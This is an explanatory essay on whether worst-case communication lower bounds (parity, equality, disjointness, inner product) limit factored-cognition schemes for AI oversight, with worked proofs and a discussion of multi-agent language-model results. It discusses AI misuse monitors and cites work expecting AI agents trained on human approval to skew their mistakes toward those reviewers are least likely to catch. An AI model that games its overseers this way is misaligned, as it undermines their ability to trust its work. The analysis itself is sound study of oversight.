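# Do worst-case communication lower bounds apply to structured real-world oversight tasks?

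## What is the argument from communication bounds, and what is the objection?

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits people or machines must exchange when each has only part of the information needed to answer a question. Its best-known results are lower bounds, which are proofs that every protocol for a certain question needs at least a stated number of bits. Factored cognition, an idea from AI safety research, splits a large question into small ones, each answered by a worker who sees little of the whole. The workers pass on short messages, and some lower bounds imply that short messages are insufficient for certain questions. Critics therefore argue that the bounds limit what factored cognition can oversee. Defenders reply that the proofs concern contrived inputs, which real tasks seldom resemble.

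### Factored cognition

Suppose a chemical company files a thirty-chapter dossier to get a licence for a new plant, and the licensing officer has one afternoon to judge it. She gives each of thirty reviewers one chapter and asks them to write half a page about it. From here on, the officer is the judge, the reviewers are workers, the half-pages are their reports, and the division into chapters is the split.

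This arrangement catches some faults easily. If chapter 12 contains an arithmetic error, its reviewer finds it and reports it in one line. Other faults are conflicts between chapters. For example, chapter 4 might set a relief valve to open at 8 bar, while chapter 21 says that the vessel it protects bursts at 6 bar. Each chapter is sound by itself, so both reviewers may report no problems. The officer will notice the conflict only if both reviewers include the pressure in their half-page reports, and each chapter contains hundreds of other figures they could include instead.

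The research organisation Ought, which was building software for such schemes in 2018, described the aim as breaking cognitive work into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture". *Factored Cognition*, a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "factored cognition" for any process that recursively breaks hard problems into simpler ones, and connects it with two proposals for training safe AI. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants, and a new assistant then learns from the results. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

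AI oversight might need something of this kind because the judge lacks the time to read everything the model has processed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and hand people the results. Much of that research has no clear test of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so training the agents on human approval would reward work that merely looks right. One remedy the paper considers is splitting the judgement into parts that people can judge well. Lack of expertise can also force a split. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from tasks that no single human expert can verify from end to end.

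Working versions of this approach exist. In 2021 Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes the same approach for checking whether a machine-written group statement is faithful to a thousand people's opinions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a system that monitors for misuse of a model that can operate a computer. It compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. A language model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and describes the overall pattern for human staff. This second stage is meant to catch harms that show only across many interactions.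 For example, a single request to click a button looks much the same whether it comes from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

### The two-party model

Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, considered two people who each know one number and want to determine a yes-or-no fact about the pair. They take turns sending each other bits, following a procedure agreed in advance, and Yao asked for the smallest number of bits they need to find the answer.

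In the standard form, one party holds an input x, the other holds an input y, and both know the function f whose value f(x, y) they want. A protocol is a rule for every turn of the conversation. The opening message depends on x alone. The reply depends on y and on the opening message, and each later message depends on the sender's own input and everything sent so far. The exchange ends when one party can announce the answer. The cost of a protocol is the largest number of bits that it uses on any pair of inputs. The communication complexity of f is the cost of the cheapest protocol that is right on every pair:

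C(f) is the smallest number b such that some correct protocol for f uses at most b bits on every input (x, y).

That maximum builds the worst case into the definition, and a good part of the dispute goes back to it.

This model counts only the bits the parties exchange and puts no limit on their computation. It also assumes that the parties are honest and the channel is error-free. Razborov's introductory survey, *Communication Complexity*, describes the setting as one of complete mutual trust with nothing to hide. A lower bound in this model therefore applies however capable the parties are, and better training or instructions cannot overcome it.

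There is also an upper bound of n + 1 bits when each input is n bits long, because one party can send its whole input and the other can send back the answer. Some functions need far fewer bits. In Razborov's example, two parties each hold a whole number and must decide whether the numbers add up to a multiple of 2010. One party sends the remainder of its number on division by 2010, and the other replies with the answer. This takes 12 bits in total, however large the numbers are.

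Factored schemes often allow less interaction than Yao's two people had, since a worker may write one report and never hear back. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show the effect with a lookup task. One agent holds a manual of K yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry the customer needs. If the agent with the manual must write first, without knowing the question, a reliable answer takes a number of bits proportional to K. If the other agent asks first, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one, for a total of seven bits with a 64-entry manual. A lower bound for unrestricted conversation also holds for one-way reports, which can require many more bits.

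### Four functions

Four functions recur in the argument. Three of them compare two strings of bits, one held by each party.

- Parity is whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. When two parties hold parts of one long string, they want the parity of the whole.
- Inner product is the parity of the number of positions where both strings have a one. The strings 1011 and 0110 both have a one only in the third position, so the count is one and the answer is odd.
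- Equality is the question whether the two strings are identical. For 1011 and 1010 the answer is no, because of the last bit.
- Disjointness is the question whether two sets have no element in common. A string stands for a set by marking its members with ones, so 1011 is the set {1, 3, 4} and 0100 is the set {2}. These two sets are disjoint.

The table keeps one party's string at 1011 and varies the other's.

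| Second string | Parity of all eight bits | Inner product | Equal? | Disjoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | even | odd | yes | no |
| 0110 | odd | odd | no | no |
| 0100 | even | even | no | yes |
| 1010 | odd | even | no | no |

Equality and disjointness have counterparts in oversight. Two offices may want to know whether their copies of a file match, or whether anyone on the list of reviewers is also on the list of shareholders. Inner product matters to the argument because it requires so much communication, but computing it would only show whether the number of names that appear on both lists is odd, which hardly anyone needs to know.

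For parity, one party needs to send the other only one bit, even though changing any bit of the string reverses the answer. Yao's example, deciding whether the sum of two numbers is odd, also needs only one bit. Razborov explains that for the other three problems, any protocol that is always correct needs a number of bits proportional to n, so it saves little or nothing over sending the whole input.

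### The argument

With these pieces in place the argument against factored cognition is short.

1. For some functions of a divided input, every protocol needs about as many bits as one party's whole input contains.
2. In factored cognition, workers pass on reports much shorter than the material they read. That is the point of the scheme, since the judge has no time for more.
3. Some judgements that an overseer must make amount to computing such a function, with the relevant material divided among different workers.
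4. For those judgements the reports carry fewer bits than the lower bound demands.
5. So no set of instructions to the workers, and no amount of skill on their part, will make the scheme right on every input.

A chapter of 20,000 words is roughly a million bits at eight bits a character, and half a page is about 12,000. If answering the officer's question required as many bits as a chapter contains, her reviewers' half-pages would be too short by a factor of about eighty.

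Much of the argument's appeal is that communication bounds are unconditional, whereas many beliefs about which problems are hard for computers rest on unproven assumptions. UNSW's *Communication complexity* (2025), a university news article on newer results in the field, explains that an unconditional limit holds independently of any such assumption. Nayebi (2025) applied the same kind of reasoning to AI alignment. He proved that when a group of agents, including humans, must approximately agree on a list of objectives, and the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the overhead of reaching agreement. The theorem is about agreeing on goals and has little direct bearing on checking a dossier, but it shows why the approach attracts people who worry about very capable systems, since the limit remains as the systems improve.

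In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each is asked for the probability that the two match. If both types are equally likely and the order and delivery are independent, each agent correctly answers 50 per cent whatever it has seen, so the two reports together reveal nothing about what either agent saw. The observations are complements, meaning that each is more valuable when combined with the other, and a report based on one alone can leave out the information that makes the combination useful.

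Safety assessments may share this property. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the uncertainties in separate research results are correlated, because the results share assumptions and methods and come from agents with the same training. An overall assessment that gets these correlations wrong can be badly flawed even if no piece of evidence is wrong. They doubt that existing schemes for splitting up a judgement handle this well.

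### The objection

Computer scientists usually respond to a lower bound by changing the question. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, tells his students that knowing what is impossible frees them to restate the problem, weaken the guarantee they want, or restrict the inputs. The objection to the argument above makes all three changes to the overseer's problem. It is an objection to the third step, that real judgements amount to computing the hard functions under the conditions that make them hard, and not to the theorems. It has four parts.

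The bounds concern worst-case inputs. A lower bound of a million bits guarantees that some pair of inputs needs a million bits, but a protocol might still settle almost every dossier the officer receives with a few hundred. On this view, she should care about the input distribution, meaning how likely each possible input is. The half-page calculation above treated every string of characters as a possible chapter, and almost all such strings are gibberish.

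Overseers can also accept approximate answers. Missing one position can flip the value of an inner product, but an officer who only wants to know roughly how many figures disagree can miss a few. Allowing a small error can greatly reduce the resources a problem requires. Roughgarden's opening example is a program that counts the distinct items in a long stream of data. An exact count takes memory proportional to the number of possible items, while a randomized program that gives a close estimate with high probability needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of that number.

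The third part is randomized protocols, in which the parties may toss coins and may err, provided that they are right with probability at least two-thirds on every input. Repeating the protocol soon makes errors very rare. Equality then takes about log n bits instead of n, and only a handful if the parties have public randomness, meaning random bits that all of them can read without sending anything. Disjointness and inner product still take on the order of n bits, so randomness alone is not enough to support the objection.

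Shared priors can also shorten messages. Yao's two people know the function and their own inputs, but they share no other background. Two reviewers of a chemical plant have read the same textbooks, and two copies of a language model have the same weights. If they start from a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, a report only needs to include what its reader wouldn't expect. For example, one reviewer can write "standard design, except for the valve" instead of describing the whole design.

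A general defence of factored cognition assumes that the tasks have local structure, meaning that the answer depends mainly on small groups of nearby parts, with little information passing between groups. Equality tests that take little communication don't need this assumption. The dossier would have local structure if most faults lay inside single chapters and the chapters affected one another only through a short list of pressures, temperatures and flow rates. Each reviewer could then report the listed figures, which would reveal the conflict over the valve.

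People who find this plausible can point to large engineering projects, which divide into teams that know each other's work mainly through brief specifications. Much of a chief engineer's skill goes into keeping those specifications brief. Anthropic's monitoring system offers some evidence too. Staff compared its summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 per cent accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98 per cent complete enough. Its accounts of overall patterns, where links between interactions matter most, were harder to check, and Sumers and colleagues report no comparable figure for them. Even the connector example supports both sides, since a single bit from each agent, naming the type, would have been enough to settle the question.

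On rare inputs, defenders of the argument can cite Bowkis and colleagues, who expect that training AI agents to win human approval will skew their mistakes toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the dossiers that reach the officer are not a random sample. Shared priors can also hurt as well as help, because workers with the same training tend to share the same blind spots.

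Divided tasks that look equally ordinary can also need very different amounts of communication. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) analyses teams of language-model agents who each hold part of a long input. Retrieving the entry that matches a given key takes almost no communication. Following a chain of several facts takes a lot when each fact points to the next and different agents hold them. A reviewer who looks up a vessel's rated pressure is retrieving an entry, while one who traces a change in feedstock through temperature and pressure to a valve setting is doing something closer to following a chain.

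## Which tasks need long messages, and is parity one of them?

Of the four functions, only parity needs little communication when the protocol must always be right. The lower-bound proofs for equality, disjointness and inner product show why those functions need much more. By convention, the two parties in these proofs are Alice, who holds an n-bit string x, and Bob, who holds an n-bit string y.

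### Why parity is cheap

Alice counts the ones in her string and sends Bob one bit, 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Bob combines this with the parity of his own string and sends back the answer. This takes two bits, however long the strings are. Arora and Barak (2007) add in *Computational Complexity* that no protocol can use fewer, because the answer depends on both strings, so each party must send something.

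Each additional worker adds one bit of communication. If the licensing officer wanted to know whether the total number of ones in her thirty chapters is odd, each reviewer could send her the parity of one chapter. She could then work out the answer from thirty bits, even though the chapters contain roughly thirty million.

Other questions about the whole input need only short messages for the same reason. To find out whether ones outnumber zeros in the two strings together, Alice sends the number of ones in hers, which takes 20 bits for a string of a million bits. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* treats parity as one case of state tracking, in which each piece of the input changes a system that has a fixed number of possible states. Suppose a logbook contains hundreds of instructions to open a valve, close it or reverse its position. A worker with fifty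 consecutive pages doesn't know whether the valve was open or closed before the first of them, but the combined effect of the instructions on those pages is always to open the valve, close it, reverse it or leave it alone. The worker can report which of the four it is in two bits, and the judge can apply the reports in order.

Parity takes a language model a lot of work to compute, even when the messages are short. The same paper proves that when w language-model agents split a string of N bits, the total number of reasoning steps needed for parity grows in proportion to N, while the number of messages grows only in proportion to w. If copies of a model instead each read the whole string, reason for a number of steps proportional to log N, and then vote, the number of copies required grows exponentially in some power of N. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, agents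 that split the string and merged the parities of neighbouring chunks did better than this kind of voting, most clearly on long strings.

### Other senses in which parity is hard

Somebody has to read every bit to be sure of the parity, since any unread bit could change it. This limits how much the workers can skip, but not how short their reports can be.

Parity is also fragile when workers make mistakes, because flipping any bit flips the answer. Suppose each of the thirty reviewers gets her own chapter's parity right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The combined answer is right when an even number of reviewers err, which happens only about 77 per cent of the time. More careful reviewers, or two reviewers for each chapter, would reduce these errors, but longer reports would not.

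Finally, if the bits are random, no part of the string reveals anything about the parity of the whole. Even someone who knows all but one bit has only a 50% chance of guessing it. The pieces are complements in the most extreme form, as in Chu and Shen's connector example, which is equivalent to the parity of two bits. A scheme will therefore fail on parity if workers report only their opinion of the final answer, but it will succeed if each worker reports the parity of its own part.

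The length of a single report depends on how many of Alice's strings Bob needs to tell apart. Two strings need different reports only if they give different answers for some string Bob might hold. For parity, all of Alice's even-parity strings can share one report and all her odd-parity strings another, so one bit is enough. For equality, each of the 2ⁿ strings needs its own report, which takes n bits. This count determines the required length when Alice sends one report and Bob then answers. If they can exchange several messages, proving a lower bound takes more than this count.

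### Equality and fooling sets

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a three-bit string, and a protocol decides whether the strings are equal using at most two bits, including the bit that announces the answer. Two bits allow at most four different conversations. Alice and Bob can hold the same string in eight ways, so at least two of these must produce the same conversation. Suppose this happens when both hold 010 and when both hold 110.

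| | Bob holds 010 | Bob holds 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice holds 010 | equal | not equal |
| Alice holds 110 | not equal | equal |

In the top right cell, Alice holds 010 and Bob holds 110. Alice's first bit depends only on her string, so she sends the same bit as when both hold 010. Because the two conversations are identical, Bob would receive that bit if both held 110, and he replies as he would in that case. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so the conversation runs as before and ends with the wrong answer, "equal".

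Each of the eight equal pairs therefore needs its own conversation. At least one more conversation must end in "not equal", which makes nine. Three bits allow only eight, so the protocol needs four. For strings of length n there are 2ⁿ equal pairs, so by the same count the protocol needs at least n + 1 bits. That matches the general upper bound, so no protocol that is always right can do better than sending the whole string.

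The eight equal pairs are an example of a fooling set. In general, a fooling set for f is a collection of input pairs that meets two conditions:

- f has the same value on every pair in the collection.
- For any two of its pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), f has the opposite value on at least one of the swapped pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y).

No two members can share a conversation, so C(f) is at least log₂ of the number of members.

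For disjointness, Roughgarden uses the pairs in which Alice holds a set S and Bob holds everything outside S. All 2ⁿ of these pairs are disjoint. For any two different sets S and T, one contains an element that the other lacks, so swapping Bob's sets between their pairs makes at least one pair overlap. A protocol that is always right therefore needs at least n bits for disjointness too. Parity has no fooling set with more than two members, because there are only two parities, and if Alice's strings in two of the pairs have the same parity, swapping Bob's strings doesn't change the answer.

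### Inner product and discrepancy

Fooling sets apply only to protocols that never err. If the parties may toss coins and occasionally be wrong, equality needs few bits of communication, but inner product still needs many. The proof for inner product, like the swapping argument, uses the fact that the input pairs producing a given conversation always form a rectangle. This means they are all the pairs that combine a string from some set A for Alice with a string from some set B for Bob.

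A protocol gives the same answer for every pair in a rectangle. If half of those pairs have an odd inner product and half an even one, the answer is right for only half of them. Discrepancy measures how unbalanced a rectangle can be. When all pairs of strings are equally likely, the discrepancy of a rectangle is the difference between its numbers of even and odd pairs, divided by 4ⁿ, the total number of pairs of strings. The discrepancy of a function is the largest discrepancy of any rectangle.

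Inner product for two-bit strings looks like this, with + for even and − for odd.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | + | + | + | + |
| 01 | + | − | + | − |
| 10 | + | + | − | − |
| 11 | + | − | − | + |

Any two different rows agree in exactly two of the four columns, and for longer strings they agree in exactly half of the columns. This is because Alice's strings for the two rows differ in at least one position. Flipping Bob's bit at that position changes the sign in one row but not the other, so each column where the rows agree is paired with one where they disagree.

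Rows with so little in common cannot contain a large, lopsided rectangle. Lindsey's lemma makes this exact, and *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (2009) includes a short proof. Write the table as a matrix M of +1s and −1s. Because of the half-and-half agreement, M stretches every vector by a factor of exactly √(2ⁿ). The difference between even and odd pairs in a rectangle is the product of three things: a vector of length √|A| that marks the chosen rows, the matrix M, and a vector of length √|B| that marks the chosen columns. It follows that

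|even − odd| ≤ √(|A| · |B| · 2ⁿ).

A and B each have at most 2ⁿ members, so the difference is at most 2^(3n/2). Dividing this by 4ⁿ gives a discrepancy of at most 2^(−n/2).

A protocol that uses c bits produces at most 2^c rectangles, and each adds at most 2^(−n/2) to the gap between its chance of being right and its chance of being wrong. If the protocol is right with probability ½ + ε, that gap is 2ε, so

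2ε ≤ 2^c · 2^(−n/2), which means c ≥ n/2 − log₂(1/(2ε)).

A protocol that is right two-thirds of the time needs at least n/2 − 1.6 bits of communication, and one that is right 50.05 per cent of the time needs at least n/2 − 10. For strings of a million bits, even that second protocol, which is barely better than guessing, needs at least 499,990 bits. These bounds also hold for randomized protocols, because a randomized protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones, and at least one of those does as well on average over all pairs of strings. For protocols that are always right, a related argument from the rank of the matrix raises the bound from n/2 to n.

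*A discrepancy lower bound for information complexity* (2011) shows that, on random inputs, any protocol for inner product with an error rate of 10 per cent must reveal information about the strings in proportion to n. The long messages are therefore not mostly padding that a better encoding could remove.

### Disjointness

Randomized protocols for disjointness also need a number of bits proportional to n, so sending the whole input is optimal up to a constant factor, according to the University of Waterloo course notes *Set Disjointness*. But *Communication Lower Bounds Using Dual Polynomials* (2008) notes that the discrepancy method gives no useful bound here, because disjointness has high discrepancy.

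This is because a few bits are enough to do slightly better than guessing. Suppose Alice and Bob use public randomness to pick one of the n elements, and Alice sends a bit to tell Bob whether she has it. If both have it, Bob answers "not disjoint". Otherwise he answers "disjoint" with probability ½ + 1/(4n). This protocol uses two bits and is right with probability at least ½ + 1/(4n) on every input. So a lower bound that covers protocols barely better than guessing cannot be close to n.

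The proof therefore has to rely on the protocol being right much more often than that. It also needs an input distribution on which short conversations fail, and Roughgarden explains why the obvious candidates are too easy. Two random subsets of a large collection almost certainly overlap, so Bob can answer "not disjoint" without hearing from Alice. Random sets of about √n elements may or may not overlap, but Alice can list hers in about √n · log n bits. Whenever the two sets are drawn independently, some protocol needs only about that many bits.

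Razborov's 1992 distribution avoids these problems by making the sets large and correlated. Each set contains a quarter of the elements. The two sets are disjoint with probability 3/4 and otherwise share exactly one element. The hard step is proving that every rectangle consisting almost entirely of disjoint pairs is exponentially small. Any larger rectangle contains a sizeable share of pairs with one common element, and the protocol gives the wrong answer on those. A protocol with few errors must therefore cover much of the distribution with exponentially small rectangles. That takes exponentially many rectangles, so the length of the protocol's conversations must grow in proportion to n.

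### Index

In the index problem, Alice holds a table of n bits, Bob holds a position i, and they want to find the bit at that position. This generalizes Chu and Shen's manual, and here too about log₂ n + 1 bits are enough if Bob sends i first. If Alice instead sends a single report without knowing i, she needs n bits to guarantee the right answer, and still a number of bits proportional to n if the answer only has to be right most of the time.

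Roughgarden proves the randomized bound by counting. Suppose Alice sends at most n/10 bits, so that there are at most 2^(n/10) possible reports. Each report determines Bob's answers to all n possible questions. Those answers match a table well only if they differ from it in fewer than a quarter of its entries. Once n is around 300, the possible sets of answers match fewer than half of the 2ⁿ tables. For the rest, Bob is wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, so his error rate on random tables and positions is at least one in eight.

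Conversation can help in less obvious ways than letting one party ask a direct question. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a map of who knows whom among n people. Alice holds a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and Bob holds one in which nobody knows anybody else. The groups can have at most one person in common. Determining whether they share a person takes on the order of n bits with a single report. Roughgarden describes a conversation that takes only on the order of (log n)² bits, because each person named at least halves the part of the map left to consider.

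Such lower bounds are a reason to let the judge ask follow-up questions. They are a serious objection only to schemes in which every worker must write before anyone knows what matters.

### Costs compared, and the meaning of "parity-like"

In this table, the columns for free conversation include the bit that announces the answer. The one-way column counts a single report from Alice, who holds the table in the index problem.

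| Function | Deterministic, free conversation | Randomized, free conversation | One-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Equality | n + 1 | a handful with public randomness | n; a handful with public randomness |
| Inner product | about n | order n | n; order n with randomness |
| Disjointness | about n | order n | n; order n with randomness |
| Index | about log n | about log n | n; order n with randomness |

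Plain parity and inner product both end by taking the parity of many terms. Each term in plain parity belongs to one party, so each party can combine its own terms before sending anything. But each term in inner product depends on whether Alice and Bob both have a one at a given position, which neither can work out alone. Yu, a computer scientist at Princeton, proved that if a two-party question requires C bits of communication, then finding the parity of the answers to n separate copies requires on the order of n · C bits, even for a success rate barely above one-half. The theorem assumes that C is large enough and that the number of rounds of conversation is fixed. A single term of inner product requires too little communication for the theorem to apply, so inner product needs its own proof.

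A task does not necessarily need long messages just because each of its terms depends on both parties' inputs; how the terms combine matters as much. *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity* (Sawettamalya and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of n numbers that differ by exactly one at each position. Neither can tell from their own list who is ahead at any position. Yet the number of positions where Alice leads, minus the number where Bob leads, equals her total minus his, so Bob can compute it once Alice sends her total, which takes about log n bits.

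"Parity-like hardness" should therefore mean that, for a given split and input distribution, reports much shorter than the workers' parts leave the judge with almost even odds. The discrepancy argument establishes this property for inner product, and low discrepancy is the formal condition. Plain parity does not have the property, since two bits are enough to determine the answer. Disjointness does not have it either, although a reliable answer takes about as much communication as for inner product. Two reviewers who compare a tenth of their lists have a reasonable chance of finding an overlap if there are many, and some chance even if there is only one. With inner product, comparing nine-tenths of two random strings still leaves them with almost even odds of guessing the answer.

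## What does a bound for two parties mean for many workers?

The proofs so far concern two parties, Alice and Bob, but factored cognition may use thirty reviewers or thousands of copies of a model. Two-party bounds still apply to these larger groups, because one can divide the workers into two sets and count the bits that pass between them.

### Cutting the tree in two

Suppose the licensing officer's reviewers can call on assistants, who can call on assistants of their own. A line through this tree divides everyone, including the officer, into two groups. Alice plays everyone in one group and holds all the material they can read, and Bob does the same for the other group. They only have to send each other the messages that cross the line, because one person plays both the sender and the receiver of any other message. The whole scheme is therefore a two-party protocol. If it always gives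 the right answer, the crossing messages must add up to at least C(f) bits, where f is the officer's question with its input divided along that line.

The total covers every call in both directions, so questions count as well as reports. If a worker on one side reads material from the other, that material counts too.

If each side holds a string of a million bits and the officer wants the inner product, about a million bits must cross the line. With messages of no more than 1,000 bits, that requires at least about 1,000 messages. Fifteen reviewers who each send one message across the line supply at most 15,000 bits, less than 2 per cent of what is needed. Adding layers of assistants on either side doesn't help, because messages between assistants on the same side don't cross the line.

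Draisma, Kushilevitz and Weinreb (2009), in *Partition Arguments in Multiparty Communication Complexity*, describe splitting the parties into two groups as the main technique for proving lower bounds with more than two parties. One tries every possible split and keeps the highest bound. They also show that even the highest bound can be far too low. Suppose three reviewers each hold a list of names from a directory of n people. They know in advance that either no name appears on two lists, or exactly one name appears on all three and there is no other overlap. Any split puts two of the lists in the same group, and two lists are enough to tell which case holds, so the bound is only about one bit. But three separate reviewers need a number of bits proportional to n.

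That example relies on a promise about the lists. Draisma and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists without any promise if the protocol may use randomness. For some three-party functions, every line gives a bound of order log n at most, but the parties must exchange on the order of n bits. A scheme that sends enough bits across every line to meet these bounds may therefore still fail.

### The linear ceiling

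As in the two-party model, workers can always send everything they hold, so no lower bound can be much larger than the length of the input. For the officer's thirty chapters, that limit is about 30 million bits, or 30,000 messages of 1,000 bits. We can use a bound to prove that half-page summaries are too short, but not that judging a dossier takes more communication than sending it. Computing time has no such limit, and for some problems the number of steps in every known method grows exponentially with the length of the input.

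A thousand messages would be a heavy load for human reviewers, but software can exchange that many easily. If the officer's workers are trustworthy, they can pass the million bits among themselves and send her only the answer.

Copying everything requires a recipient who can read it all. When each worker can read only a few pages, the number of workers needed to process the material depends on how hard the computation is, which communication bounds don't determine.

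### The same question under a different split

Computing inner product takes a lot of communication when one party holds all of x and the other holds all of y. It takes far less if the strings are divided among thirty workers so that each worker's piece of x covers the same positions as its piece of y. Each worker can then compute its own terms and report their parity, which takes thirty bits in total instead of a million. Equality and disjointness also take thirty bits, because each worker can report in one bit whether its two pieces match or overlap. In the chemical dossier, a reviewer who received both chapter 4 and chapter 21 would find the conflict over the relief valve without any communication.

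How material is divided between two parties can change how much they must communicate. For example, Alice and Bob might need to work out the combined effect of a list of k instructions, each of which rearranges five balls in five bins. If Alice holds the first half of the list and Bob the second, Alice can work out the combined effect of her half and send it in seven bits, because there are only 120 possible rearrangements. If Alice instead holds the odd-numbered instructions and Bob the even-numbered ones, they need a number of bits proportional to k, a known result used in a proof in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*.

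Handing out the material at random does not reliably avoid the bound. *Distributed Algorithms for Large-Scale Graphs* (2013) proves that disjointness still takes communication proportional to the input length, on average over random splits, even with randomized protocols. For each element, the bit for Alice's set and the bit for Bob's set go to different parties about half the time, so about half of the original problem remains.

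### Functions that are hard under every even split

In the early 1980s, Papadimitriou and Sipser proposed a stricter measure called best-partition complexity, in which the parties may choose the split of the input that requires the least communication, as long as each receives half of the bits. The split must be equal because otherwise, as Hayes (2011) points out in *Separating the k-party communication complexity hierarchy*, one party could take the whole input and no communication would be needed.

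Hayes constructs a function that still requires a lot of communication under this measure. The function is defined on a network of n points, each with the same fixed number of links and one input bit. It computes whether the number of links with a one at both ends is odd or even. The network is an expander, which here means that any two large groups with no points in common have at least one link between them.

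However the parties divide the points, some link has one end on each side. We pick such a link, set the neighbours of its two ends to zero, and remove all these points. Both sides still have many points left, so another link crosses between them, and we can repeat the step many times. Once we set all the unused points to zero, the chosen links form an ordinary inner product, with each party holding one bit of every pair. The number of pairs is proportional to n, so the communication must be too.

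The constant is small, however. With about 64 links per point, as in Hayes's construction, the argument guarantees roughly n/500 pairs. For a million input bits, the bound is about 2,000 bits, or two reports of 1,000 bits each. The network also has to be highly connected. If the points formed a single chain, the parties could split it in the middle and finish by exchanging only a few bits.

Knop, in *The Diptych of Communication Complexity Classes in the Best-partition Model*, gives a general method based on earlier work by Lam and Ruzzo. For inner product, the input contains two strings of length n and a number s, and the parties must rotate the second string by s places before taking its inner product with the first. For any even split of the input, some rotation gives at least n/8 positions where each party holds one of the two bits. With strings of a million bits, the parties must therefore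 communicate at least as much as they would for an inner product of length 125,000.

But the number s is only 20 bits long. If the officer reads it before handing out the material, she can give matching positions to the same worker and then needs only one bit from each worker. So a function can be hard under every split fixed in advance, yet easy if the overseer reads a small part of the input before choosing the split.

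Looking at part of the input before choosing how to split it doesn't always help. One example is deciding whether a network contains a triangle, meaning three members who are all linked to one another. The input has one bit for each of the n possible links. *On Multipartition Communication Complexity* (Ďuriš, Hromkovič and colleagues, 2001) reports a proof that protocols that are always right need a number of bits proportional to n under every even split. The result still holds if the protocol can use up to 2^(c√n) different splits, for some small constant c, so an overseer who inspects up to c√n of the possible links before choosing a split gains essentially nothing.

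### A relay with a tiny memory

Short messages can support complicated computations if there are enough of them. Suppose each worker in a long relay receives a number from 1 to 5, reads one bit of the input, and passes on a number from 1 to 5, so every message carries less than three bits. The designer decides in advance which bit each worker reads, and different workers may read the same bit.

Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that relays like this, with a length polynomial in n, can compute exactly the functions in a class called NC¹. These are the functions that a circuit of simple logic gates can compute when its depth, the longest path from input to output, grows only in proportion to log n. The class includes all four functions from the argument, as well as majority, which tests whether more than half the bits are ones. So a relay that can store only a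 number from 1 to 5 can compute the majority of a million bits, even though counting the ones takes a 20-bit memory.

The trick is to encode answers as shuffles of the five numbers. Suppose one stretch of relay applies a shuffle γ if statement A is true and changes nothing if A is false. Another does the same with a shuffle δ for statement B. To compute "A and B", the designer chains four stretches together:

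1. apply γ if A is true;
2. apply δ if B is true;
3. undo γ if A is true;
4. undo δ if B is true.

If A is false, only δ and its reversal take place, and they cancel. If B is false, γ and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both are true, the result depends on the order of the shuffles, and with five numbers one can choose γ and δ so that the four shuffles don't cancel. The remaining shuffle then represents "true" at the next gate. Each layer of gates makes the relay at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d workers, or about a million at depth 10.

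This is consistent with the cut argument. A simple relay for inner product reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, using four possible memory states. It stores the running parity and, between xᵢ and yᵢ, the value of xᵢ. With strings of a million bits, it crosses between x and y about two million times and carries about three million bits across, well above the lower bound. If the relay had to read all of x before any of y, it would cross only once, and its memory at that point would serve as a one-way report. Roughgarden uses this connection to prove that programs that read a data stream once need a large memory to answer certain questions.

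Barrington's theorem shows that a worker's narrow view doesn't by itself limit what the group can compute. But somebody must first reduce the question to a shallow circuit, and nobody has done that for deciding whether a chemical plant is safe. Even with such a circuit, a single mistake along the relay can change the answer.

### Three patterns in teams of language models

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) studies similar questions for language models. Each of w agents receives an equal share of an input of length N. The agents are all copies of the same transformer, the type of network behind current language models. At each step, an agent writes one token of its own reasoning or sends one token to one or all of the other agents. A manager agent gives the final answer.

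The theory counts messages, total steps across all agents, and depth, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order and roughly corresponds to waiting time. Two general results limit what a team can gain. A single agent can imitate the whole team by taking each agent's turn in order, so splitting the work reduces the total number of steps by at most a constant factor. If the number of messages stays fixed however many agents share the input, a single agent could already solve the task in a fixed number of steps, so saving time requires more messages.

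The paper works out the resources needed for three tasks, ignoring constant factors. In the last row, k is the number of facts in the chain.

| Task | Messages | Depth | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that goes with a key | fixed | fixed | w |
| State tracking, including parity | w | N/w + log w | N |
| k-hop reasoning: follow a chain of k facts | k | k | up to w · k |

For recall, each agent searches its own part of the input and only the agent that finds the key needs to send anything, so a longer input adds almost no waiting time.

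State tracking benefits most from dividing the work among agents. As with the valve logbook, each agent works out the combined effect of its own part, and neighbouring agents merge their results in pairs until a single result remains. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent processes 32 bits and five rounds of merging follow, so the depth is about 37 steps instead of 1,024.

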